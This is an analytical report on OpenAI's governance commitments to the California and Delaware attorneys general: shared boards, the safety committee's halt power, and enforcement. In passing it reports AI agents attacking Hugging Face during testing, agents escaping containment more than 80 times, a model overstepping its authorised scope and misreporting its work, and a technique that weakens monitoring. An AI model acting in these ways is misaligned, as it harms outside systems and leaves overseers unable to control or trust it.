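After the recapitalization, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors. Seven also joined the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks, joined both boards in July 2026. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, bringing it to 11 directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026 by advocates critical of OpenAI, gives the same number.

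Nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board: Bret Taylor (who chairs both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Vélez and Vince. Over the year, the shared directors' portion of the Foundation's board fell from 88% to 82%, but their number rose from seven to nine.

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's account is the better authority.

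Christiano's appointment responded to a condition that each state had worded differently. Delaware required the Foundation's board to have, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. His appointment clearly satisfies this. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum required "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. In October 2025, "current" naturally meant someone already on the board, and OpenAI itself wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Instead of moving an existing director, OpenAI recruited Christiano. California could object, but the objection would be weak because the purpose was to have a second separate director, and there is one.

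The *OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suspects a public relations motive, because it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The motive may well have been mixed, but Christiano is close to the kind of director critics had asked for. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to find an independent director with expertise relevant to safety oversight. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and evaluated advanced models for the US government. He remains a government adviser, and in that role he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

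A second separate director makes little difference in a vote, because the two would still need four of the nine shared directors for a majority on the 11-member board. He could matter more when the interests of the Foundation and the company conflict. A charity can refer such a question to a committee of directors who have no stake in the other side, and courts tend to give weight to such a committee's decisions. Until September 2026 the Foundation had only one separate director to put on a committee of this kind.

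### Two sets of duties

The nine shared directors owe different duties depending on which board is meeting. At the Foundation, they must serve the mission. At the company, they have a PBC director's duty to balance several interests, except on safety and security issues, where they must consider only the mission. The two duties can therefore require different decisions on other issues.

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. These terms favor the Foundation on paper, but nine of the board's 11 members are also responsible for the company's costs.

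The attorneys general addressed this with training. Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take an annual course so that they understand that their "duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is accurate for the Foundation but overstates their duties at the company, where stockholders' interests legally count on matters other than safety and security. The company's Chief Compliance Officer gives the course with outside counsel, so the directors learn about loyalty to the charity partly from an employee of the business. The training would help directors who hadn't noticed the conflict, but it can't do much about a director who has noticed it and still puts the company first.

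The memorandum also has rules on independence, but they apply to the company's board. Under paragraph 15, a majority of its directors must be independent, meaning they are neither employees nor managers and, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so the board easily passes the first test. The second depends on the directors judging one another. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A customer can be a good director, but the shared boards would be harmless only if the directors were indifferent to OpenAI's commercial success, and being independent of its management does not make them so.

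Paragraph 16 requires conflict-of-interest policies and three committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, each made up entirely of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed, and OpenAI had not published the details of its conflict policy.

### The dealings aired in the Musk litigation

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, and the evidence gave critics specific transactions to point to. The *OpenAI Report Card* summarises them as a pattern of self-dealing:

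- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held personal stakes in Cerebras.
- OpenAI was in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman holds about $1.7 billion.
- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that OpenAI counts among its "Frontier Partners".

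Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion, according to the same summary. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

These are allegations by opponents, and owning part of a supplier is not misconduct in itself. A director with a personal interest can usually avoid a breach by disclosing the interest and leaving the decision to directors who have none. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to want Cerebras's chips. The legal questions would be whether the interested directors stood aside and whether the price was fair.

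These conflicts also differ from the one the shared boards create. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier, the company and the Foundation would both lose, and the supplier's owners would gain. Separating the boards would not prevent that, but it would give the Foundation more people free to investigate. The Cerebras contract is the most interesting for the attorneys general because it came after OpenAI had promised them "robust" conflict policies. To find out whether paragraph 16 works, they could start by asking how the board approved that deal.

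### Whether the control is only nominal

On the day the recapitalization closed, Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told the Associated Press that the Foundation's control was illusory because he saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the business behind it. In the same report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Taylor said the nonprofit remained in control.

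Weissman's "ever" is an overstatement. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although the dismissal did not last, and Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Weissman's claim is better supported if he means that the nonprofit has never won a serious dispute with the business.

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported more specific concerns. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role", but that much would depend on its members, their relationship to OpenAI, and how far the two boards overlapped. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be free of profit incentives. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both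 boards. The overlap has since turned out to be closer to what Bell feared.

OpenAI defends sharing directors between the Foundation and the company as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Taylor said that the company has the same mission as the Foundation. The attorneys general relied on similar reasoning when they accepted shared boards and wrote the directors' duties into the agreements. Under paragraph 5, each shared director owes loyalty to the mission as a director of the Foundation, and that duty continues when the same person acts as a director of the company. Bonta said that the concessions he secured would ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", according to the California Department of Justice.

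Having the same directors on the boards of the Foundation and the company has some merit. Directors who sit on the company's board know what the company is doing, while a fully separate Foundation board would depend on what managers chose to tell it. An attorney general might also find shared directors easier to hold to account, because they could hardly claim that the Foundation was unaware of something they had heard at the company.

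But the reply assumes that people with two roles will keep them apart, which would be unusually hard when using the Foundation's main power. To dismiss the company's board for neglecting the mission, at least four of the nine shared directors would have to vote to dismiss themselves or their colleagues, over decisions in which most of them had taken part. A director might do this over a scandal that involved somebody else, but would be much less likely to do it over a shared judgement, such as how fast to develop a model. Those are the decisions for which the public would most want an outside check.

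Not For Private Gain also argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first, Class N stock mainly protects those directors from large investors such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, during Musk's takeover bid, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, and that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders. On this view, the stock could work as designed without helping the mission. A charity ordinarily chooses its own directors, so if the Foundation's board neglects the mission, no investor or voter can replace it, and an attorney general would have to ask a court to act.

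The Foundation's staffing gives the critics some further support. Its director of operations was an early member of OpenAI, and another of its first senior hires had been a vice president there, according to an OpenAI update that said the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this is not necessarily a full account of his views. It is still an odd division of labour for the chair of both boards to describe, because the Foundation's safety role was the main thing the attorneys general had preserved.

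Replacing the shared directors would help but would not remove every reason to favour the business. A completely separate board would still run a charity that has most of its wealth in one company and holds a warrant that pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation's directors could answer that a richer charity can do more good, and under the Foundation's broad mission this would be a respectable reason to let the company move faster.

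## The safety committee and its power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of an AI model, so the Foundation can do this without dismissing any of the company's directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not for Private Gain letters, called this authority one of two "silver linings" in the settlement, according to Obsolete. The other was the mission-only rule, which forbids the company's directors to consider profit when deciding safety and security issues.

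### Where the committee's authority comes from

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to advise the full board, and Altman and several senior employees were among its members. Four months later, after a 90-day review, OpenAI gave the seats to outside directors. The Decoder named them as Zico Kolter, the new chair, who runs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Senior managers would brief them on the safety of major models, and the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". That description left it unclear whether the committee could delay one if the rest of the board disagreed.

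The October 2025 agreements are clearer. Under paragraph 11 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum, the committee itself "has and will continue to have" authority to require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a model's release. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same power and describes the committee as "a critical decision maker" for the whole OpenAI enterprise.

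Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit. The committee's powers come from a unanimous written consent of 15 September 2024, a resolution that all the directors signed instead of meeting. The part the memorandum quotes covers the safety of "model development and deployment", so the committee oversees more than releases.

Before the recapitalization, the committee could rely on the nonprofit's direct control of the for-profit unit. But OpenAI Group PBC has its own board, and its managers do not ordinarily take orders from a committee of a stockholder's board, even if the stockholder is important. Paragraph 9 therefore requires the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

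An approval right normally means the company needs the committee's agreement before it acts, which is much stronger than a chance to object. But an "effective" approval right may be only some other arrangement with the same practical result. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, and outsiders cannot tell what that practice was. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 consent. Bonta's office is better placed to find out, because OpenAI must promptly send it the contract and any material amendment. Delaware's announcement contains nothing about a contract, although Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 7 of Jennings's full Statement of No Objection as the source of the same right.

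Both states require the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Kolter was to hold the post when the recapitalization closed, and the rule would bind any successor. Under paragraph 10, he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as the company's directors. That access helps only if managers tell the directors about a problem. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its models before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

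Neither state restricts who else may serve on the committee. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, who is not on that board, joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody has left, two of the five members, Kolter and Christiano, serve only the Foundation. If a simple majority decides, they need one more vote to halt a release.

The most useful part of paragraph 11 is probably that it lets the committee halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Delaware's list has almost identical wording. OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release under its own Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability. Without paragraph 11, managers could answer an objection by pointing out that the model had met the framework's requirements. The committee's power matters because OpenAI can relax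 the framework. In August 2026 the company was rewriting it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

However, paragraph 11 does not require the committee to halt anything. The committee could approve every model and still comply, although members who approved models without looking at them would probably breach their duty of care to the Foundation.

### How the mission-only rule changes a director's job

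Paragraph 8 says the company's certificate of incorporation must require its board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Obsolete obtained the certificate and quotes its wording that directors "must solely consider the Mission". Delaware secured the same rule.

Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion in sales, and that testers think the extra month might uncover a serious flaw. OpenAI's directors must disregard the lost sales, whereas the directors of an ordinary PBC can weigh them against the public benefit and the interests of the people the flaw might hurt.

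The memorandum describes this rule as "consistent with Section 141(a)" of Delaware's corporation law, which puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Companies can use this exception to limit their directors' usual powers or give some of those powers to other people. OpenAI uses the exception in its certificate to rule out certain reasons for a decision.

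A stockholder might object that the PBC statute requires directors to balance stockholders' returns against other interests, and that a certificate can't cancel a statutory duty. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) allows the change, that the PBC statute sets no minimum weight for returns, and that investors bought or accepted their shares with the rule in place. The reply looks sound, but the rule is unusual enough that a judge might need to be persuaded.

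The rule also protects cautious directors. Three committee members owe duties to the company's stockholders as well as to the Foundation, and without the rule a stockholder could accuse them of disloyalty for voting to give up revenue. Paragraph 8 expressly covers members' committee work, so they can answer that the certificate required them to ignore the revenue.

It is less certain that the rule will make reluctant directors more cautious. A director who wants to release a model can argue that sales pay for research, or repeat what OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta about staying at the cutting edge. The directors could make the same decision they would have made without the rule and record different reasons for it. Still, an email in which a director argues for a release because investors are waiting would be damaging evidence, which it would not be at an ordinary PBC.

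The rule is addressed to the board, but employees make most safety decisions. Not For Private Gain lists several of these decisions from the weeks around the Hugging Face attack, including how to test an unreleased model, how closely to supervise it and how soon to resume testing after a partial repair. Managers work under the board's direction, so the directors should make them follow the same rule. But paragraph 8 does not directly forbid managers to consider a launch date when making safety decisions.

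Ordinary PBC directors must consider people whom the company's conduct materially affects, such as the owners of a computer system that an AI agent attacks. Read literally, the words "any other interest" also mean that OpenAI's directors may consider those people only as part of the humanity that the mission is supposed to benefit. A judge seems very unlikely to hold that a victim's interests don't count, and the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly about investors.

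### What counts as a safety issue

The rule and the committee's approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement defines. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase either, according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders do not know which actions need the committee's approval.

In practice the company's managers probably decide first whether a question is about safety, because they choose what to bring to the committee. They have some reason to interpret the phrase narrowly, since the directors can consider revenue when a question is about the product but not when it is about safety. Kolter may notice a question that managers have put in the wrong category, but only if it reaches the company's board.

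Kolter interprets the phrase broadly. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) published just after the recapitalization, he said the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential concerns. The article's examples ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. His interpretation should carry weight while he is chair, but a successor could take a narrower view.

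Even people acting in good faith could find it difficult to tell whether some decisions concern safety. Not For Private Gain cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. An engineer could reasonably see this as a question of performance and cost, but it is also a safety issue because OpenAI relies on monitoring to find out when its models misbehave. OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon is harder to classify because it was both a sale and a decision about how the military would use AI. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it.

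The memorandum covers teenagers' safety separately in paragraph 12, under which OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. Delaware's announcement doesn't include this commitment, although Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 10 of the full Statement as a source for it.

Paragraph 12 is a very weak promise. It sets no minimum standard, deadline or measure of success, so OpenAI would arguably comply as long as it kept doing something. Not For Private Gain rates the company "partially compliant", crediting it with parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers but citing experts who doubt these are adequate. Other states have sued without relying on the clause. Florida did so in June 2026, and its attorney general accused OpenAI of putting "children at great risk" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November at least eight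 states had sued over harm to children and adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

The mission-only rule might do more for teenagers than the clause that mentions them. If a chatbot's effect on a distressed 15-year-old is a safety issue, as Kolter's interpretation implies, the rule bars the company's directors from considering how much a safeguard would reduce use of the product. That would be a significant constraint on a consumer technology company, whose income depends on that use.

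### Whether OpenAI took "safely" out of its mission

The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI "quietly dropped" explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. If so, directors following the mission-only rule would be relying on a mission that no longer explicitly mentioned safety. The claim relies on a February 2026 Fortune article, which reported that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years and had removed the word "safely".

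A mission statement is only a description, which a charity can reword fairly freely, but the nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum preserves the mission "as currently codified" in that certificate and requires the company to have the same mission. The Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". Not For Private Gain, a consistent critic of OpenAI, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated the company compliant on this point.

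On this evidence, critics are right that OpenAI dropped the word from a mission statement, but wrong that it removed safety from the mission. The edit may still reflect OpenAI's priorities. Its legal effect is probably small, because a lawyer arguing that directors had neglected safety would cite the certificate and Delaware's description of the nonprofit's "public safety mission".

Paragraph 3 also has a weakness, because it fixes the nonprofit's mission only "as of the Recapitalization". OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the mission in the company's charter, but not before changing the mission in the Foundation's. Changing only the Foundation's mission would at least break the promise that the two are identical.

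Even if the mission includes safety, directors must still decide how much risk to accept. When Jennings announced her decision, she spoke of AI's potential to speed up medical research and bring information to communities that lack it. A director who expects a model to do those things could vote to release it early while considering only the mission. Not For Private Gain also criticizes OpenAI for sometimes describing its mission as building AGI. A director who made the same mistake would see almost any delay as a setback.

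### From a risk finding to a halt

A halt would normally start with a test result. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In August 2026, after internal evaluations of the then-unreleased Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

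Before a major release, managers brief the committee. Its members can ask for more data, which may delay the model without a formal decision. They can also require a safeguard, such as limiting who may use the model's hacking abilities, or refuse the release. The contract should then oblige the company to comply. If the company's directors discuss the matter, they must ignore the lost sales, and Kolter may attend as an observer.

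If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. Either step would need the support of people who sit on both boards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability and states that OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain had objected that the Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. The company was improvising the protections as it needed them. Committee members would have had no agreed standard for judging them, and the authority to halt a release regardless of thresholds matters most when there is no such standard.

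### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many others, he said, the committee's requests for information before a final review delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

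Kolter testified under oath and was in a position to know, so it is hard to dismiss the committee as powerless. But he was describing his own committee, and the quoted passages contain no model names, dates or lengths of delay. The committee had existed in its new form since September 2024, so the two requests may have come before the attorneys general set their conditions. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to be worth fighting over. A costly delay that managers opposed would be a better test, and Kolter's answer suggests there had been none by May.

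The committee also had a part in OpenAI's response to the July 2026 attack. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident with "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on its tighter infrastructure controls and their effect. These statements describe a committee that received information after the attack, but they don't show whether it demanded any control that managers would not have chosen themselves.

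Nothing is publicly known about the committee's role in OpenAI's best-known decision to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between avoiding "laziness", which the new model did better, and keeping a model within scope. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and neither report mentions the committee.

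The committee may have ordered the delay or caused it by asking questions, as Kolter testified it had done with other models. Managers may equally have decided on their own and told the committee later. If they did, the delay would be evidence of the company's caution under intense public scrutiny, but little evidence of the effect of the attorneys general's conditions. OpenAI could settle this with one sentence in the annual public report that the memorandum requires.

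### Harm before release

The agreements spell out the committee's power over releases, but a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Bonta later filed, alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments. If so, the committee could review every release and still miss the period when the models are most dangerous.

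The committee can reasonably argue that its authority also covers training and testing. The 2024 consent covers model development, and the approval right in paragraph 9 follows the consent. Requiring a more secure test environment is also a mitigation measure in the ordinary sense. The company could reply that "up to and including halting the release" is the most the committee can demand, and that stopping a training run is a different and possibly more expensive step. The committee probably has the better argument, because a body that oversees development needs some means of correcting it. Its members would still want the question settled before an incident in which several hundred agents are attacking another company.

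OpenAI's own safety documents are inconsistent about models the company uses internally. The Preparedness Framework applies to them. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, and one difference is that it largely covers models deployed externally.

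### Notice of changes, and who does the work

The Foundation's board created the committee's powers by resolution and can presumably change them the same way. Under paragraph 11, the Foundation must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. The paragraph sets no minimum notice period. The 21-day period in paragraph 19 does not apply, and neither does Bonta's right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. When the committee's contract is amended, OpenAI only has to send a copy "promptly", which could be after the amendment takes effect. Delaware's broader right to notice would probably cover a serious cut to the committee's powers.

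There is a reasonable case for requiring notice instead of consent. A charity's board has to be able to reorganise its committees, and an attorney general who could veto each change would be partly running the charity. Notice also gives the attorney general time to object or sue if a change looks like a way around the agreement. But the requirement covers the committee's authority, not its membership. The Foundation could replace a demanding member with a compliant one without telling either state in advance, which would probably weaken the committee more than a change to its written powers.

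The members also have other jobs. Kolter is a professor and D'Angelo runs Quora, and neither could read through months of a model's test results alone. The Foundation has no known oversight staff to help them, so they seem to depend mostly on briefings from the managers they oversee.

The memorandum has no clause requiring the Foundation "to properly staff and resource" the committee, although the *OpenAI Report Card* claims it does. The closest is paragraph 13, which requires the company, not the Foundation, to supply staff and other resources, and doesn't mention the committee. Not For Private Gain describes that paragraph more accurately, as a general duty to supply resources that ought to include help with oversight.

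The difference matters for enforcement. If the Foundation asked for ten safety researchers to work for the committee and the company refused, the Foundation's board could overrule it. But if the Foundation never asks, the company has not obviously broken paragraph 13. An attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors were careless to oversee one of the world's leading AI developers without any staff of their own.

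The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams over roughly two years, including the one responsible for preparedness. On that timeline, at least some of this would have happened before the agreements. If the accusation is right, it also matters for the committee, because part-time directors without staff rely on teams like these to tell them that a model is dangerous.

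## How a breach would be found and enforced

Most of OpenAI's October 2025 promises concern board meetings, internal contracts and decisions inside a research lab, so Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them to detect a breach.

### What OpenAI has to report

The California Department of Justice's memorandum provides for regular meetings with Bonta's office. Under paragraph 18, senior people from the company must be available every quarter, and more often "as needed", and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda beforehand and supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".

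The attorney general's office can ask for up to six meetings a year. OpenAI's people only have to be available, so the meetings could lapse without a breach if an attorney general lost interest. "Operations" is a broad word, and a state lawyer could reasonably argue that it covers a failed safety test. But an official who doesn't know about the test won't put it on the agenda, and paragraph 18 doesn't clearly oblige OpenAI to bring it up.

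The choice of committee is also odd, because paragraph 18 gives Bonta's office no right to meet the Safety and Security Committee, whose directors can halt a release. Some of them may also sit on the committee the office can meet. The office can invite Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, but he could decline unless it used its power to compel testimony.

Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. The company will naturally write about its successes, and it could comply fully without mentioning a safety incident, a delayed model or a committee request that managers resisted.

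The notice rules are much stricter. The 21-day notice rule in paragraph 19 covers a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material cut to the rights of the Class N stock, and a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21 days. Under paragraph 20, Bonta's office may hire experts to review these changes, and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs.

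OpenAI would struggle to hide most of these changes. Newspapers would report a merger of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars within hours. Outsiders are far less likely to notice managers withholding a test result from the safety committee, and withholding one would trigger neither a notice nor the right to experts paid by OpenAI. If Bonta wanted a machine learning specialist to examine how OpenAI contains its agents, his office would have to pay for it, at least until a court awarded costs.

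No clause specifically requires OpenAI to report safety incidents to Bonta. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, according to the Associated Press. Bonta's later complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Some of those episodes may have been trivial, but the number is large given that Bonta had been entitled to quarterly meetings for most of a year.

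Bonta's office also says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would keep sharing information. Both accounts could be true, since a company can share a lot of information and still withhold the answers that would hurt it most in court.

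Both offices had served subpoenas by early November (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026; Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). They can do this under their general powers, without the memorandum. Subpoenas are more useful than the meetings for finding a breach that OpenAI would rather not discuss. The meetings mainly help officials work out what to demand and from whom.

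Jennings seems to have fewer ways to learn of a breach than Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice listed eight commitments when it announced her decision, and only one, advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, is about keeping her informed. She worked closely with Bonta during the review, so she may learn from him what comes up in California's meetings.

The public probably won't learn much about the meetings. In January 2025 CalMatters asked Bonta's office whether OpenAI had replied to the office's first letter, and a spokesperson declined to comment on an ongoing investigation. Declining is normal and often sensible, but it means outsiders can't easily check whether the officials are using the access they bargained for.

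### Technical expertise in the two offices

Jennings's known preparation for the recapitalization was legal and financial. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that she wanted an investment bank to help value OpenAI's assets, and she later hired Moelis. A bank can judge whether 26% of the company was a fair price for what the charity gave up, but not whether a test environment will contain an AI agent. Her office's announcement named no technical adviser.

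Bonta has announced a more ambitious plan, telling Reuters in early 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". He also said state authorities had told OpenAI that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. The legislature was considering a bill that would require his office to set up a programme to build AI expertise.

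He gave that interview while his office was investigating Musk's company xAI over sexually explicit images that its chatbot had produced without people's consent. He also mentioned chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or tell them how to kill themselves. Investigators can establish much of that by reading the conversations. But judging whether OpenAI had adequately secured a model with Critical cyber capabilities would take people who have done such testing themselves, and AI companies compete hard to hire them.

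The shortage of engineers matters less in court than one might expect. Lawyers can check whether the Foundation has two directors who don't sit on the company's board, whether a notice arrived on time, and whether the contract giving the safety committee its approval right exists. They can also find out whether managers respect that right by reading minutes and emails, which lawyers do well. They would need engineers to show that the committee approved a model it should have stopped, but a judge would mostly defer to the committee on that question.

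A lack of technical training is a bigger problem before a breach comes to light than after. An official without it may sit through a year of quarterly meetings and miss a statement that should have prompted a follow-up question.

### The memorandum's terms on disputes

Under paragraph 24 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes. Bonta doesn't have to negotiate first or give OpenAI time to fix a breach, so he could file suit on the day he learned of one.

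However, Bonta could sue only the Foundation on the memorandum. Under paragraph 23, the terms apply only to the parties, which are the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and OpenAI, Inc., now the Foundation. OpenAI Group PBC is not a party, although many of the promises are that the company will publish reports, send executives to meetings, supply the Foundation with staff and set up independent committees. If the company failed to publish its annual report, Bonta would have to ask the court to order the Foundation to make the company publish it, presumably by using the Foundation's power over the company's directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so compliance might be quick.

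Renny Hwang, who signed for the nonprofit, is a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, which is part of the business. The company could therefore hardly claim that it didn't know the terms, but knowing them doesn't make it a party to the contract.

Paragraph 27 sets no expiry date and lets the parties end the memorandum only if both consent in writing. OpenAI therefore can't withdraw on its own, and the attorney general can't cancel the agreement to punish a breach. Ordinary contract law might still let him end it if OpenAI had obtained it by fraud.

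OpenAI might also rely on the heading above the conditions, "Representations". In law, a representation is usually a statement that something is true, not a promise to do something. If OpenAI honestly planned in October 2025 to keep the safety committee in the nonprofit, it could argue that its representation was true when made and that a later change of plan didn't make it false. This argument looks weak because the list opens with "It is therefore agreed" and most of the clauses set out what OpenAI or one of its boards "will" do.

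Bonta's promise not to object has its own conditions, set out in paragraph 22. He relied on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. His promise holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, nothing changed materially enough to require updated information, and the nonprofit's board approved the transaction. Paragraph 28 adds that he relied "solely" on what OpenAI had told him and waived none of his rights. A judge would have to read that reservation alongside the promise, because if Bonta could object at any time for any reason, the promise would have no effect.

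Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the agreed terms. If an executive had assured Bonta's staff during the talks that OpenAI would, for example, hire 50 more safety researchers, the state couldn't sue to enforce that assurance. The state might still cite the assurance to argue that OpenAI had supplied inaccurate information.

The memorandum sets no fines or other penalties for a breach. If the Foundation gave notice 10 days late, the state would find it hard to prove that the delay cost it money. The memorandum also gives Bonta no veto, so even for the four changes in paragraph 19, he has to persuade a judge if the Foundation rejects his objections.

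The lack of a court order may matter more. Attorneys general often file a complaint and an agreed judgment on the same day, which makes the settlement a court order. If the defendant breaks a term, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies. Bonta signed a contract instead. To enforce it, he must sue, prove the breach and win an order, and OpenAI would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. In effect, OpenAI could break a promise once and face only a lawsuit and embarrassment. It probably would have resisted an agreed judgment, since that would have required a public complaint against it while investors were waiting for the deal to close.

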